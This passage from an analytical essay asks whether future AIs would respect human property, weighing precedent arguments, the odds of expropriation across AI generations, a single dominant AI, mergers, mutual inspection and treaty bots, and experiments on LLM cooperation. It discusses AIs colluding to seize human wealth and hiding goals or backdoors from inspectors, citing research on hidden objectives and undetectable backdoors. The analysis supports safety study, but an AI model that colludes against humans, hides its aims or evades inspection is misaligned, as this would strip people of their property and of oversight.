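Assadi is wary of relying on the example of pensioners because people have special feelings about the old. Assadi therefore uses hunter-gatherers to show that property doesn't depend on such feelings. Most hunter-gatherers expect a successful hunter to share the kill. If he keeps it for himself, the others mock and shun him, and may eventually murder him. Assadi concludes that secure property comes from rules that help large societies coordinate, not from instinct, so AIs without human instincts could have it too. But AIs could respect each other's property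 in order to coordinate and still treat useless owners much worse than people treat the old.

Pensioners also have a lot of power, because they vote in large numbers and own much of the wealth in rich countries. Humans would have no such power in the future under debate, but retired AIs might. An AI whose work nobody wants could still own power stations and pay others to guard them. Suppose humans own 5 units of wealth, retired AIs 45 and working AIs 50. Robbing only the humans would make every AI about 5 percent richer, but robbing the retired AIs too would double the working AIs' wealth. Retired AIs therefore have good reason to worry about any rule that singles out useless owners, which makes them promising allies for humans.

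However, AIs would have more to gain from robbing humans than the young have from robbing the old. Pensioners die within a few decades and leave most of their property to younger people, so seizing it would often just bring an inheritance forward. Humans would leave their property to other humans, so AIs might never get it by waiting.

### A small chance, repeated

The fear of obsolescence has to restrain every generation of AIs, not just the one that overtakes humans. Caplan used this to attack Hanson's retiree argument. Ems would think so much faster than people that they would live through thousands of years in one human year. Caplan supposes that each generation of ems has a 0.5 percent chance of expropriating humanity. The chance that a given generation doesn't is 0.995, so over 100 generations the chance that at least one does is

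1 − 0.995¹⁰⁰ ≈ 0.39,

or about 40 percent in a single human year. After two years it would be 63 percent, and the chance of humans keeping their property for ten years would be less than 1 percent.

Caplan doesn't expect this to happen. He thinks ems are very unlikely and that employers would mostly copy docile people who posed no threat. He uses the calculation to show what follows from Hanson's own account of the future.

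Hanson replied in *Caplan on Age of Em*, on the blog Overcoming Bias, that Caplan had read the passage as more reassuring than it was. The book calls a human retirement "a reasonable hope", which is weaker than telling people not to worry. Hanson expects the age of ems to last only a year or two of human time and says little about what would come after it. In a second piece for Econlib, Caplan pointed out that in the calculation humans lose everything *during* that period, and asked what was wrong with the calculation, which Hanson hadn't explained in his reply.

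The result depends heavily on the 0.5 percent figure, which Caplan assumes for the sake of argument. Over 100 generations, a chance of 0.1 percent per generation adds up to about 10 percent, and a chance of 0.01 percent adds up to about 1 percent. AIs may also replace each other more slowly than ems do. If each generation lasted 20 years, a century would have only 5, and a 0.5 percent chance for each would add up to 2.5 percent.

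Rapid replacement makes each generation more afraid of becoming useless, but it also means more generations have to refrain from robbing humans. With a new generation every 2 years, there would be 50 in a century. If each had a 0.5 percent chance of robbing humans, the total risk would be 22 percent. To bring the total back down to 2.5 percent, the extra fear would have to cut each generation's chance to about a tenth of that. The earlier table suggests a much smaller effect. For an AI that discounts by 5 percent a year, expecting to be obsolete in 2 years instead of 20 lowers the risk it will accept from 2.8 to 1.1 percent.

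Caplan's calculation assumes that each generation's choice is independent of the others. If the generations all share the same values and institutions, they are more likely to make the same choice. Suppose there is a 0.5 percent chance that AIs are the kind that would rob humans at the first opportunity, and a 99.5 percent chance that no generation ever would. The first generation's chance of robbing humans is then 0.5 percent, the same figure Caplan uses. But the chance that at least one of 100 generations robs humans is also 0.5 percent, because if the first generation spares humans, all the others will too.

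In a less extreme case, the risk is equally likely to be 1 percent in every generation or zero in every generation. The average is again 0.5 percent at the start, but the risk over 100 generations is 32 percent instead of 39. Someone who had watched 100 generations leave humans alone should then put the chance of a seizure in the next one at about 0.27 percent. Each peaceful generation might also make the next more likely to respect human property, because AIs had come to expect it of each other. But Assadi's point about drifting values suggests the risk could rise over time.

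A first seizure could also make later ones more likely. Suppose each seizure takes only part of human property, and the chance of a seizure in each generation rises from 0.5 to 5 percent after the first. The chance of at least one seizure in 100 generations is still 39 percent, because the increase comes only after the first. But the average number of seizures rises from 0.5 to about 1.5, so humans who lost some of their property would be much more likely to lose the rest.

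If AIs expect obsolete AIs to be among the victims of later seizures, each generation has a reason to stop the first one, which should then be less likely than Caplan's calculation assumes. If they expect every later seizure to target humans again, the jump to 5 percent makes things worse for humans without giving any AI a reason to defend them.

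## Would AIs need precedents at all if they could unite or inspect one another?

The fear of setting a precedent makes sense only if AIs judge each other by past conduct. An AI that watches others rob humans worries because it can't know what the robbers will do next. It would have no such worry if it were the only owner left, or if all the owners had combined into a single agent. It would worry less if it could inspect the others' intentions.

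### One AI that rules alone

Assadi accepts that the precedent argument fails if one AI quickly surpasses all of human civilization. Property rights solve a coordination problem between agents, and a sole ruler has nobody to coordinate with. No coalition could rob it next, no weaker AIs could ask for higher pay, and no investors could be scared off. So *D*, the harm a seizure does to the AIs' own security as owners, would be zero. A ruler that didn't care about humans would take their property whenever it was worth more than the effort of taking it.

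Yudkowsky and Soares define "a single AI" as any amount of powerful machinery that doesn't seriously compete with itself. A million copies of one model, each with its own bank account, could look like a society of owners and still be one AI in this sense. But if each copy wanted wealth for itself, it would have to worry about the others robbing it, and the precedent argument would apply to the copies too.

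One AI might get that far ahead through a software intelligence explosion, in which AIs improve AI software and the improved AIs then do the next round of research faster. Assadi puts the chance of this at 5 to 10 percent. The estimate depends on *r*, the number of times software efficiency doubles each time the total research effort so far doubles. Progress keeps speeding up if *r* is above 1 and slows down if it is below 1.

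Suppose AIs do all the research on a fixed stock of chips, and the first doubling of total research takes 12 months. If *r* is 1.5, the software is about 2.8 times as efficient after that doubling, so the same chips do 2.8 times as much research per month. The next doubling needs twice as much research but takes 8.5 months, and the one after that takes 6. If *r* is 0.7, the next two doublings take about 15 and 18 months.

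Assadi thinks *r* for AI has recently been about as likely to be above 1 as below it, though the data are very noisy. But researchers measured it while the supply of chips and data was growing. During an explosion, nobody would have time to build many more chips, and AIs would have to produce all their own data. They could discover new facts about chess that way, but not about geography. This is why Assadi's estimate for an explosion is much lower than 50 percent.

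The estimated chance of an intelligence explosion differs from the chance that one AI ends up ruling alone, because AIs from several developers could go through an explosion together, and one AI could also come to dominate slowly.

### Is AI research already speeding up?

Better evidence about AI-accelerated research has appeared since Assadi last edited the essay in January 2026. *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), by METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, draws on unusual access to Anthropic, where METR staff worked for over eleven weeks. METR estimated that Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it did between March 2024 and October 2025, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). METR would not be surprised if the true figure were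 1.3 or 3 times the old rate. It guesses that AI accounts for about 80 percent of the speed-up, and is confident that faster growth in computing power doesn't explain it.

These findings are a reason to raise Assadi's estimate, because AIs now seem to be speeding up the research that produces better AIs. But Anthropic's supply of chips was still growing, so METR didn't observe the conditions that Assadi considers decisive. METR also found that AI could not yet make highly significant contributions to the most important parts of model training without human help.

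Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, calculates that naive extrapolation leads to superintelligence within a year if the acceleration of AI research compounds. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, stresses that METR saw no bottleneck that would stop progress from accelerating further. But Anthropic redacted METR's analysis of the bottlenecks, so outsiders can't check METR's conclusion.

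OpenAI's figures look even more dramatic. Its chief scientist published the pretraining loss of its models in *Perplexity and Intelligence* (Pachocki, 2026). This loss measures how badly a model predicts unfamiliar text before later stages of training. *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra, Denain and Cunningham, 2026) found that it had fallen about seven times faster since early 2026 than from 2022 through 2025. One commentator offers a less dramatic explanation in *gw's Shortform* (2026), which is that OpenAI had failed to scale up pretraining for two years, then fixed the problem and applied two years of ordinary research all at once.

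A sudden fall in loss doesn't have to mean an equally sudden rise in ability. Lorica (2026), in *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit*, notes that OpenAI's GPT-4o and o3 had about the same loss but scored 127 and 149 on a capability index. Much of the difference came from later training. Techkoll's *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten* (2026) reports that two capability indexes show no break in trend to match the one in OpenAI's loss.

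One AI can dominate only if it pulls away from its rivals, and fast progress alone doesn't guarantee that. Suppose developer A is ahead of developer B by six months of progress at their current pace. If both double their pace, A stays ahead by the same amount, and B needs only three months to reach the point where A is now. If only A doubles its pace, after a year its lead will have grown to 18 months of progress at the original pace.

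The public evidence doesn't show which of these is happening. *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026) compares Anthropic's loss curve with OpenAI's and shows that loss has fallen at both companies. METR measured progress with Anthropic's own version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, a score based on benchmarks. According to Bot Mutiny, Anthropic's pace since October 2025 was 1.9 times the earlier rate, but the figure fell to 1.4 times when METR included models from all developers. Anthropic might be pulling ahead, but METR suggests that Anthropic's earlier scores may instead have been too low, or that its models may be less tuned to benchmarks than other companies' models. Developers also keep their strongest models to themselves for a time, so outsiders could miss a growing lead.

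Another of Assadi's reasons for doubting that one AI will suddenly leave everyone behind is that AIs' skills are uneven. People who do well on one mental test tend to do well on others, and their scores predict how well they will do at many jobs. AIs' skills are also correlated, but in a different pattern, so a model can beat most programmers in contests and still fail at jobs those programmers find easy. METR's November tests are consistent with this. Models kept improving quickly at tasks with checkable answers, but METR's staff found none of the AI-designed evaluations useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). Uneven skills make a sudden takeover less likely, but they protect humans only while the gaps last.

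### Could rival AIs merge?

Several AIs could also become one by agreement. Yudkowsky and Soares suggest that AIs might avoid wasteful competition by building a single successor to represent their combined goals, or by finding a way to fuse their minds. For example, if one AI had 60 percent of the power and another had 40 percent, their successor could divide its resources between their goals in the same proportion. Once they had handed their property to the successor, there would again be only one AI owner, and it could rob humans without alarming other AIs.

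In the interview with Filan, Assadi calls fusing minds a "stupid" idea that people discuss because it sounds cool. Engineers can already average the internal numbers of two models of the same size, but Assadi knows of nobody who does this in a real product. This is a fair doubt about fusion, but it applies less to a jointly built successor, which could be an entirely new AI.

The two AIs would still have to agree on how much weight to give each one's goals, and Assadi's point about private information applies here. For example, fighting over 100 units of wealth might destroy 20 of them. If each AI thinks it has a 60 percent chance of winning the remaining 80, each expects 48 from a fight, so both would accept an equal merger. If each thinks its chance is 70 percent, each expects 56 and will demand at least that much. Together they would demand at least 112 units, more than the 100 available.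 They can't both be right about their chances, but an AI that revealed its weapons to prove its strength might make those weapons easier to defeat.

Each AI also has to trust the other to go through with the merger. If one hands over its property first, the other could keep its own and take control of the successor. They could transfer everything in small steps, but that would give other AIs time to notice and object. Those AIs would have good reason to object, since they would soon face an agent stronger than any of its founders.

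Matthew Barnett, who makes a version of the precedent argument, expects AIs to get better at coordinating gradually. He thinks their ability will vary, and that some will eventually coordinate much better than people can. But he expects AIs to take control of the world when they are only modestly better at it than humans and still far from perfect. People would see power becoming more concentrated and could respond before a single united agent emerged. On this view, humans would never face perfectly united AIs while humans were still in charge.

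That is reassuring about the transition, but the humans in this dispute are no longer in charge. Gradual improvement would give people time to respond only while they still had the power to do so. If AIs keep getting better at coordinating for a century after the transition, the precedent argument could protect humans at first and stop working later. Barnett's point that AIs will differ helps the rentiers more, because an AI that can't join the best coordinators still has to judge those coordinators by what they do.

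### Can AIs read each other's intentions?

AIs may be able to stop relying on precedent without becoming one agent. Yudkowsky and Soares think AIs might inspect each other's minds to check for honesty. If today's designs make this too hard, AIs could redesign themselves to be easier to read, or oversee the construction of a third AI that both sides trust. Yudkowsky and Soares admit that this sounds like a lot of trouble, but think it would be worth it because guaranteed trust would open up so many new deals. Humans couldn't take part, because they would not be skilled enough to design a trustworthy mind or to spot a proposal that would cheat them.

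Computer scientists have studied a simple version of mutual inspection. In *Program Equilibrium* (2004), Moshe Tennenholtz considers players who submit programs that can read each other before they act. One such program cooperates only if the other is an exact copy of itself. Two players who both submit it will cooperate even if they meet only once, because if either changes the program to cheat, the two will no longer match and the other will refuse to cooperate. However, a harmless difference between the programs also prevents cooperation. In 2014, Yudkowsky and several co-authors described programs that avoid this problem by proving facts about what the other program will do.

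These programs are only a few lines long, but Assadi objects that neural networks are "opaque even to themselves". Sharing their code might help, but Assadi isn't sure it would give AIs any advantage over humans, whose brains can also be scanned. Filan thinks AIs would be easier to check than people because of their training records, which would also make them easier to upgrade.

A 2025 experiment supports both of them. In *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives*, Samuel Marks and colleagues trained a model to pursue a hidden goal and asked four teams to find what was wrong with it. Three teams succeeded. The fourth team failed, and it could talk to the model but not examine its training data or internal workings. Inspection can evidently find some hidden goals, but it may require access that a rival has good reason to refuse. The teams also knew they were looking for a problem, and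 the model was much less capable than they were.

Developers already face this trade-off when they try to prove their good conduct to each other. Pachocki admits that publishing OpenAI's loss figures shows competitors where the company stands. Anthropic let METR see a lot but redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, saying it could speed up other developers. Bot Mutiny reports that, midway through, Anthropic also dropped a planned check of how it divided its computing power between safety and capabilities. AIs that used an outside inspector would have to decide how much to show it, and everyone else would have to trust the inspector even though it might want to be invited back.

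Assadi is most intrigued by the possibility of a "treaty bot", an AI that the parties to an agreement design together to enforce it. But one party might hide a flaw in the bot during construction and exploit it later. Less sophisticated parties might be unable to inspect the bot at all, which would put weak AIs in much the same position as humans.

*Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* (Shafi Goldwasser and colleagues, 2022) gives this worry mathematical support. It proves that, provided digital signatures are secure, someone who trains a model can hide a trigger in it that no practical test of its behaviour will reveal. For one simple kind of model, the trigger stays hidden even from an inspector who can read the whole network. The paper doesn't prove this stronger result for every kind of AI, and AIs building a treaty bot could insist on a design that was easier to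 check, but they couldn't assume a bot was safe just because it had passed every test.

AIs might also predict each other by simulation. Assadi would find it very useful to simulate a possible business partner in a thousand scenarios to see whether the partner would commit fraud. A partner that suspected a test could behave well until the real deal, so the simulation would have to be convincing. If it worked, AIs could see how a partner would treat other AIs instead of guessing from how it treated humans. They might also join a plot against humans without exchanging a message, because each could work out what the others would do. Assadi accepts that agents who know a great deal about each other could cooperate this way, but doubts that strangers could.

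### Two AIs that promise to rob only humans

Suppose two AIs, X and Y, each own 45 units of wealth and humans own 10. They plan to take the human property, split it equally and never rob each other. Until now, courts they share with humans have protected them both. They expect those courts to collapse after the seizure, so each will have only the other's promise to protect its property.

X has to check more than whether Y is sincere today. Y might change its mind after an upgrade, or build a successor that doesn't feel bound by the promise. It might have shown X one honest copy while a different copy controls its weapons. X also needs to know what Y means by "human". If X began as a copy of a person's mind, Y could count X as human and rob it without breaking the promise. Finally, X has to trust the tools it uses for the inspection, which is difficult if Y helped build them. Y has to check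 the same things about X.

The inspection doesn't have to be perfect. X would go from 45 units to 50, so it should accept up to a 10 percent chance that Y will take everything X has. Suppose X thinks before the inspection that this chance is 20 percent, which is too high. Suppose also that every honest AI passes the inspection and 90 percent of dishonest ones fail. Out of 100 AIs like Y, all 80 honest ones would pass, and so would 2 of the 20 dishonest ones. If Y passes, the chance that it is dishonest is therefore 2 in 82, or about 2.4 percent, and X should go ahead. If the inspection catches only half of dishonest AIs, the chance is still about 11 percent, and X should refuse.

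The standard becomes stricter as humans own less, because X has less to gain. The table shows how good the inspection has to be if X starts with the same 20 percent doubt.

| Human share of all wealth | Highest risk X would accept | Share of dishonest AIs the inspection must catch |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 50% | none |
| 10% | 10% | 56% |
| 1% | 1% | 96% |
| 0.1% | 0.1% | 99.6% |

AIs could therefore find a seizure attractive with only rough inspection while humans are fairly rich, but they would need near-perfect inspection once humans own very little. AIs would probably get better at inspection over the same period, so the danger to humans depends on whether inspection improves faster than the human share of wealth shrinks.

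Checking gets harder as the number of AIs grows. A thousand AIs that all wanted to inspect each other would need 499,500 mutual inspections. A single treaty bot would save most of this work, but an AI that had hidden a flaw in the bot could then rob all the others at once.

Inspection could also help humans, because AIs could use it to check a promise to defend every owner or to expose a plot before it began. But X and Y would both have to allow such checks, and selfish AIs would gain more from the promise that leaves humans out. Weaker AIs would have the most reason to want the wider promise. Weaker AIs that couldn't inspect X and Y would still have to judge them by their conduct, and would still be nervous if X and Y robbed humans. X and Y could ignore that worry only if they didn't need the weaker AIs' work or goodwill.

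### How well do today's AI agents cooperate?

Experiments with language models offer early evidence on whether AIs cooperate better when they can read each other. In *Evaluating LLMs in Open-Source Games* (2025), Swadesh Sistla and Max Kleiman-Weiner had models write programs to play games for them, including games in which each side is tempted to cheat. The models could read their opponents' programs and revise their own over repeated games. Some wrote cooperative programs, but others wrote programs meant to maximize their payoff or to deceive. Being able to read code made cooperation possible but didn't guarantee it. A short program is also far easier to read than the neural network that wrote it, so a model that submits an honest program could later submit a dishonest one.

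Models that reason more can be worse partners. In *Spontaneous Giving and Calculated Greed in Language Models* (2025), Yuxuan Li and Hirokazu Shirado gave each player 100 points to keep or put into a shared pool. They doubled the pool and divided it equally among all the players. In a group of four, a player gets back only 50 of the 100 points it puts in, so a selfish player should keep them, even though everyone would do better if all contributed. GPT-4o contributed 96 percent of the time, while o1, which reasons at length before answering, contributed only 20 percent.

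This result weakens the hope that smarter AIs will cooperate by default, but it does little to weaken the precedent argument, because a player in a single game has no future dealings to protect, while the AIs in this dispute expect to deal with each other for a long time. The result also counts against a united bloc of AIs, since its members would be tempted to let others do the fighting and still claim a share of the property.

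Shared resources are a closer match, because taking too much today leaves less for everyone later. In *The Subtle Art of Defection* (2025), agents built on language models managed a common resource for up to 12 rounds. Groups of cooperative agents always lasted all 12 and never overused the resource. When the researchers introduced uncooperative behaviour, such as greed or deception, the system could collapse within one to seven rounds. Such a collapse resembles the damage that Assadi expects from attacks on property, but the agents were losing something they all used. The experiment doesn't test whether they would have reacted if someone had robbed an outsider who contributed nothing.

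In the 2026 game in which Claude always contributed and Qwen never did, groups differed just as sharply. Stronger AIs may differ less, because each can work out the value of cooperation and copy whatever works. They may also be better at hiding a plan to cheat. None of these experiments gave the agents lasting property, let them inspect a partner's network, or let them rob one group and keep the proceeds. An experiment that did all three could test whether agents that can inspect each other's networks still refrain from robbing a powerless owner.
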